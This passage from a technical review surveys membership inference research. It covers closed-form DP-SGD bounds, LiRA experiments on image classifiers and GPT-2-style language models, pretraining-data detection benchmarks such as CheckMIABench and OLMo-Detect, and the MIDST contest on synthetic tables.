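Three of MICO's organisers pursued an alternative with colleagues at Microsoft. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, skip ε and calculate the best possible membership attack from the training settings alone. Suppose each record has a probability p of entering any given batch, training takes T steps, and σ is the noise setting of DP-SGD. Then, apart from an approximation error,

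$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\;\le\;\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{p\sqrt T}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),$$

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The proof replaces the complicated distribution of the noisy gradients with a single Gaussian and measures how far one record can shift it.

In one example from Cherubin and colleagues, training makes 50 passes over 10,000 records (500,000 steps) with p = 0.0001 and σ = 2, and the right-hand side comes to 0.028. At MICO's FPR of 10%, no attack could correctly identify more than 12.8% of members. A slower, exact method lowers that limit to 11.3%. At an FPR of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 3.8% and the exact method gives 1.2%, so the formula is least accurate at the low rates that matter most for privacy. Cherubin and colleagues suggest using the formula to choose settings quickly, then tightening the result with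 the exact method. They advise against using the formula when σ is below 1.

These limits are much stricter than the 98% allowed at ε = 4, partly because the noise is heavier and partly because the general inequalities have to cover the leakiest procedure with a given ε, which DP-SGD is not. For a procedure that adds Gaussian noise to one number, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible TPR at an FPR of 10% is about 36%. A contest score of 20% would look much stronger compared with that limit than with 98%.

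The formula cannot replace an audit, because it assumes the stated noise setting is correct. If a programmer forgets to clip some of the gradients, the formula gives the same result, but an audit might catch the error. The formula also assumes that the attacker sees all the intermediate weights. Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to derive a tighter bound for attackers who have only the final model.

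### LiRA against better-trained models

Everything so far concerns the most an attacker could learn. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue that published attack scores are too high for ordinary models and ordinary records. For each set-up, they trained 256 models, each on about half of the data, and used each model in turn as the target with the others as shadow models.

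The first training recipe came from the original LiRA paper. On CIFAR-10, its models had an average loss 71 times higher on test images than on training images, even though test accuracy was 93.6%. The models were highly overconfident about their training data, which LiRA exploits. The second recipe added standard measures against overfitting, including more varied alterations of the images and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The third also started from a network already trained on a large image collection.

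| Training on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Precision with 50% / 10% / 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% | 99.9% / 99.5% / 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 98.4% / 90.9% / 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 91.5% / 70.8% / 49.1% |

The models became both more accurate and much harder to attack. The pretrained models also had a different architecture, so pretraining may not fully explain the results in the last row.

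Precision, in the last column, is the share of flagged records that really are members. For these figures, Jebreel and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 0.001% and set the threshold on shadow models, because a real attacker does not know which of the target's records are members. Most evaluations set the threshold on the target itself. With roughly 25,000 non-members per model, an FPR of 0.001% then works out to 0.25 false positives, so none are allowed and precision is 100% by construction. Thresholds set on shadow models let some false positives through. For the less overfitted models, the average FPR was 0.033%, and it varied greatly between targets.

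This is partly due to a weakness in one version of LiRA. When Jebreel and colleagues used a shared variance, as Gupta and Gulati had in MICO, the false positive rate on the same models stayed at 0.002%, and precision when 1% of the records were members was 80.1% instead of 66.5%.

The effect of the share of members follows from Bayes' rule. If a share π of the candidate records are members,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}} .$$

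In the hospital example, with 1% members, a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 10%, precision is 0.002/0.101, or about 2%. The attack raises the odds that a flagged record is a member from 1:99 to 2:99, multiplying them by TPR/FPR. Differential privacy limits this ratio to at most e^ε if δ is negligible. At ε = 4, no attack can therefore exceed a precision of about 36% with 1% members or 86% with 10%.

### Which records are at risk

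Jebreel and colleagues also repeated the less overfitted CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times, changing only the random seed. At the strict threshold, LiRA flagged 4,833 records in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve. Requiring a record to be flagged in all twelve runs is a demanding test, and any two runs shared about half of the records that either had flagged. Risk rankings were more consistent between runs. The rankings of all 50,000 images had an average correlation of 0.83 between runs, and two runs' lists of the 500 most exposed images shared 330 on average.

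These runs also retrained the target models, so a record may have been exposed in one run and safe in the next. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed similar disagreement between attacks on the same target model. Three attacks with equal FPRs, including LiRA, identified largely different CIFAR-10 training records, and so did three copies of Shokri's attack that differed only in their random seeds. At an FPR of 0.1%, combining attacks raised the TPR to five times that of the best single attack.

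Jebreel and colleagues conclude from the unstable results that it is unwise to trust any individual accusation of membership. Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluating with a single attack underestimates the danger. Both can be right, because an attacker needs confidence about a particular person, while an auditor wants to know how many people attackers could expose.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, three of the four researchers behind the LiRA experiments, argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) that these attacks pose little practical threat and do not justify the accuracy lost to differential privacy. They consider an attack a real threat only if the training data could reveal something sensitive, the model is not overfitted, and the model's accuracy is within 5% of the best available. The attack must also reach 95% precision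 when 10% of candidates are members, using a reasonable amount of computation.

They then checked 13 attacks across 61 attack-dataset combinations. Only 16 combinations met the precision requirement. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, 10 passed, and seven of those 37 also used a competitive model. No attack met all the conditions.

That count is less damning than it sounds. LiRA passed the precision test on CIFAR-10 and failed partly because the classifier under attack was only 90% accurate, while the best reach 99.5%. This criticism applies to the experiment and leaves open how LiRA would do against a better classifier. The newer LiRA experiments partly answer that question, and their CIFAR-10 results support the sceptics. The computation requirement is harder to defend. The review rates any attack that needs two or more additional models as computationally demanding,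 but MICO's models took an average of 15 GPU minutes each, and at that rate 256 shadow models would take 64 GPU hours.

The review's argument about sensitive data is also too strong. The review argues that unless the training set covers a whole population, someone else could share the target's known attributes, so the target can plausibly deny that their data was used. This is reasonable for a record consisting of an age and a postcode, but it gives little protection to a patient whose scan the attacker already has. Even without proof, an 80% chance that someone attended an addiction clinic can harm that person.

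Auditing researchers mainly reply that average scores describe typical records and can miss the worst case, such as a patient with a rare condition. According to the review itself, some records stay vulnerable even in models that do not overfit. Measures against overfitting can lower the average score without guaranteeing protection for those records, whereas a differential privacy guarantee covers every record. That guarantee need not be very strict to meet the review's own standard. To reach 95% precision when 10% of the records tested are members, an attack's TPR has to be 171 times its FPR, and any ε below about 5.1 rules that out if δ is negligible.

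## Language models and synthetic data, 2023 to 2026

MICO's text track concerned film-review sentences that the organisers had used to fine-tune an existing language model. Fine-tuning follows pretraining, in which a model processes an enormous collection of text and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Whether a particular text was in that collection matters to authors with a copyright claim, people whose personal details are online, and anyone who suspects that a model was trained on the questions later used to test it.

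Pretraining lacks much of what MICO's entrants relied on. A model usually passes over its data about once, so a single document is unlikely to leave a trace. Training each shadow model would take as much compute as another pretraining run. Evaluators can rarely randomize which documents a model trains on, so they have to look for non-members afterwards. Membership is also harder to define. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with it. A lightly paraphrased training document no longer matches the original but can still contain the same sensitive facts.

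### Cheap scores and a misleading test

Most attacks on pretrained models therefore use only the probabilities that the target assigns to the tokens of a text. The simplest score is the loss, averaged over the m tokens:

$$L(x)=-\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

As with classifiers, a low loss may only mean that the record is easy to predict. To correct for this, the zlib score divides the loss by the text's zlib-compressed length. Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs a lower loss to count as a member. Another score, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the K% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict. With K = 20, it uses 20 tokens from a 100-token text.

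The researchers who proposed Min-K% in 2023 tested it on their own benchmark, WikiMIA, which used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. But articles from different years differ in their subjects and wording. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple blind baseline, which looked only at which words an article contained and never consulted the model, had a TPR of 94.7% at an FPR of 5%. It far outperformed the best attack proposed on WikiMIA.

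Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, drew members from the training portion of the Pile and non-members from its test portion. (Suri was the runner-up in MICO's image track.) They ran five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Computer code was the only type of text that gave an AUC of 0.6 or more. For the largest model on the Pile as a whole, the AUCs ranged from 0.511 to 0.558, and the best attack compared the target model's loss with that of one other language model.

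Duan and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the single pass over so much data and partly to overlap between member and non-member texts. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data. When they changed a few tokens in member texts, the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. An audit based on such attacks could miss a leak of the same information in slightly different words.

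### LiRA on four thousand language models

These results left open whether the attacks were too weak or the models leaked too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, set out to settle this by training shadow models despite the computation required. They trained over 4,000 models with the architecture of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. For each experiment, they drew a pool of web texts and trained each model on a random half of it. Members and non-members therefore came from the same distribution, and for every text, some shadow models had been trained on it and others had not.

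The experiments used LiRA with 128 shadow models, because doubling the number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model was trained for one pass over 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard rule for making the best use of a computing budget.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

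LiRA clearly beat chance, so earlier attacks failed partly because their low-compute scores were weak. But its AUC never reached 0.7, even with far more shadow models than an outsider could normally train.

When Hayes and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack, so the last column does not show that large models are safe. They had expected the results in that column to be roughly equal at every size and could not fully explain why they varied. The planned number of training passes also made a difference. The model with 140 million parameters had an AUC of 0.573 after the first pass of a ten-pass run, compared with about 0.68 when they planned only one pass, which they attribute to the learning rate.

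Repeating the training data raised the attack's AUC substantially. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. When Hayes and colleagues used half the data twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. Ten passes raised the 140-million-parameter model's AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. However, at the lowest false positive rates, where the attack makes the confident identifications that harm individuals, it caught fewer members after the second pass than after the first.

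LiRA's results for individual texts were unstable. For many members, the probability that LiRA would flag them was close to 50%, and it varied enough with the random seed and the target model to change the classification. Longer texts and texts that the model processed late in training tended to be more vulnerable. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were members and 29% were false positives, compared with 50% non-members among all candidates.

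Hayes and colleagues then checked whether the model would reproduce those 713 texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. For the most exposed text, the probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of obtaining the continuation. The researchers found no correlation between membership scores and ease of extraction.

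MICO's organisers had argued in 2022 that a model that resists membership inference will probably resist reconstruction too. This experiment does not contradict them, because it concerns texts whose membership leaked but whose contents did not. A counterexample would be a training text that the model can reproduce but LiRA cannot identify, and examining only the 1,000 highest scores could not reveal one. The result does undermine the use of a high membership score as a warning that a model may reproduce a text, so an auditor concerned about extraction has to test for it directly.

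### The benchmarks of 2026

Duan and colleagues had released their data as a benchmark called MIMIR, which had a subtler flaw. They had removed non-members that shared too much text with the training data, but filtering only the non-members made them differ from the members. On some of the resulting splits, other researchers' blind baseline reached an AUC of 0.86.

CheckMIABench avoids this by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the data before training and often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Texts processed before a checkpoint are members for that checkpoint, and texts still to come are non-members from the same distribution. Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, and six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. None was significantly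 above chance, but with a standard error of about 0.013, the test could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) obtained higher scores on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They collected nine types of text from all stages of training. They counted a text as a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then used a search procedure to pick members with a similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates. The blind baseline's average AUC was 0.50, the chance level expected when members and non-members are well matched.

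Two of the 18 attacks tied for the highest average AUC, 0.68. One was the zlib score, among the oldest and simplest of the attacks. Its AUC ranged from 0.59 on pretraining text to 0.78 on text from the middle stage of training, where a set of curated mathematics problems was especially easy to detect. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUCs moved by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 gap between the best attack and chance.

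The other joint winner was a version of CAMIA, an attack that tracks how a model's predictions change over the course of a text. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* reports that CAMIA raised the TPR from 20.11% to 32.00% at an FPR of 1%, using MIMIR's arXiv data and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Duan and colleagues had found AUCs of only 0.512 to 0.531 on unfiltered arXiv data for a Pythia model of that size, which is hard to reconcile with an older attack identifying 20% of members. A test on one of MIMIR's filtered splits would explain the difference. On OLMo-Detect's better-matched data, CAMIA did no better than zlib.

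Other recent attacks use the model's internals. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) take one training step that makes the model worse at the tested text and measure how far its internal activations move. A simple classifier uses these changes to guess membership. They report large gains over earlier attacks, but they first fine-tuned their target models on the members to induce strong memorisation. Their non-members were facts from after pretraining or questions with false answers, so the classifier might partly be separating familiar facts from unfamiliar or false ones. These experiments therefore don't show that the method would work on ordinary pretraining data. The paper is also inconsistent about the main effect, describing smaller changes for members in the abstract and stronger ones in the introduction.

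### Proving that a model trained on a text

Suppose a novelist sues a developer because a membership attack flagged the novelist's book as training data. The result is good evidence only if the attack would rarely have flagged the book if the model had been trained without it. The novelist cannot retrain the model to find out. Testing other books gives a false positive rate for those books, but they may be newer, less often quoted or written in another style, so the rate may not apply to the novelist's book. On this argument, even a high score from a membership attack cannot prove that a model trained on an existing text.

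A novelist could plant a canary before publication by generating 1,000 random strings, including one chosen at random in the book, and keeping the others secret. If the model never trained on the book, the published string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. This gives a known false positive rate without retraining, much as the coin flips do in a one-run audit. But the method doesn't work for books already in print. A developer may also filter out strange strings, and a string that appears only once may affect the model too little to detect.

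The second reply is to test a whole collection of documents, since weak evidence from each one adds up. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much this helps. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using the same data in the same order except for some inserted documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched on source, length and difficulty, with one document from each pair chosen at random for insertion. Because the original model differed only in not having seen the insertions, it served as an almost ideal shadow model.

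The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that neither model had seen, with one document of each pair then inserted once into the training data. Training on a document raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2% on average, relative to its partner. The inserted document showed the larger gain in 85.4% of pairs. Yet comparing the two models with a single threshold for all documents caught only 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, because the effect varied too much between documents. Its standard deviation was 0.0309, against a mean of 0.0221 (in units of log-probability per token).

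Averaging over many pairs reduces that variation but leaves the mean intact. If d is the mean difference within pairs divided by its standard deviation, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level is about

$$n\approx\Big(\frac{1.645+0.842}{d}\Big)^2 .$$

Here d is 0.71, so 13 pairs are enough. The number depends heavily on the shadow model.

| Shadow model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
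|---|---|---|
| Original run, same data order | 0.767 | 13 |
| Original recipe, different data order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before this stage | 0.603 | 87 |

Without any shadow model, the loss had an AUC of 0.519 and the zlib score had an AUC of 0.517. The zlib score did better on OLMo-Detect, with an AUC of 0.68, perhaps partly because OLMo-Detect does not match texts by difficulty, although the two studies also used different types of text.

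The collection test also has a serious weakness. The inserted documents included many arXiv papers, and training on them made the model better at predicting arXiv papers it had never seen. This gain was 0.0421 per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 gain from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding documents does not correct this bias. To use the test, a novelist would need comparable writing that the developer certainly did not have, such as unpublished chapters, and most people who suspect a company used their work probably don't have enough of it.

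Repeating a document in the training data makes its presence easier to detect. For arXiv papers inserted once, twice, four times and eight times, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 6%, 14%, 41% and 79%. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. Later training weakens the effect, and papers and other documents inserted near the start of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect. The fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant weakened it much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

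### MIDST and synthetic tables

Some organisations keep a model private and release only the synthetic data it generates, but this does not always protect the people in the original records as they hope. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) attacked fine-tuned language models using only their synthetic text and did significantly better than guessing. Their co-author Santiago Zanella-Béguelin was a MICO organiser.

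MIDST, a contest at SaTML 2025, tested membership inference against models that generate synthetic tables. Its organisers at Canada's Vector Institute used records from a Czech bank to train diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four tracks, one for each combination of single or linked tables and white-box or black-box access. The contest drew over 700 submissions from 71 participants. Tartan Federer, a team from Carnegie Mellon University, won every track.

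| Track | Winner's TPR at 10% FPR | Runner-up's TPR |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, single table | 46% | 39% |
| White-box, linked tables | 35% | none awarded |
| Black-box, single table | 25% | 22% |
| Black-box, linked tables | 23% | 20% |

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Winning the MIDST Challenge*, explain the winning method. To train a diffusion model, developers mix a record x₀ with random noise ε,

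$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where α_t shrinks as the time step t grows, and the model learns to predict ε from the mixture. Its prediction error tends to be smaller for members. A leading attack on image models, SecMI, uses a more elaborate version of this error but performed close to chance on tables. The plain error worked better, though the result depended heavily on which noise the attacker happened to draw. With one fixed draw, the TPR on single tables was at best 24.7%. The best of 1,000 draws gave 36.3%, but a real attacker would not know which one that was.

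The team addressed this by computing each record's error for 300 draws at each of seven time steps and feeding all 2,100 numbers into a small neural network they had trained on models with known members. This raised the TPR to 44.8%. In the black-box tracks, where entrants had only the synthetic table, the team trained its own diffusion model on that table and computed the errors from that model.

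MIDST reused much of MICO's design, including the scoring rule, but gave entrants only 30 open models of each type instead of 100. According to Vector Institute's *Announcing the Winners of the MIDST Challenge!* (2025), training the contest's 450 models took about 1,500 GPU hours, or about 200 minutes per model, compared with 15 in MICO. MIDST also tested something different, which was whether synthetic data protects privacy without a differential privacy guarantee. Microsoft did not publish its winners' scores, so readers cannot tell from the announcements which contest's models leaked more.

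White-box access seems to have mattered more in MIDST than in MICO. The winner's TPR on single tables in MIDST was 46% with white-box access and 25% without it. Black-box attackers could query the model in MICO but not in MIDST, so much of this gap may come from being able to compute the model's error on a chosen record. Yan Pang, the runner-up in the white-box single-table track, used gradients and scored 39%. As in MICO's image track, a gradient attack came second to one based on how well the model predicts.

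The 46% is also weak evidence about synthetic tables in general. Entrants could attack either of two single-table generators, TabDDPM and TabSyn, and only their best result counted. Most chose TabDDPM, and those who tried both did better against it. Shafieinejad and colleagues do not know whether TabSyn is more private or merely less studied.

They were also surprised by the lower scores for linked tables. The challenge points came from the same table of bank transactions in every track, so the extra tables should have given attackers more information. The linked tables came from a different generator, which may explain some of the difference. Entrants may also have lacked a good way to use the additional information. *FERMI*, a later paper by Mahyar, Shafieinejad and colleagues, takes up that problem with an attack designed to use the tables linked to the one under attack.
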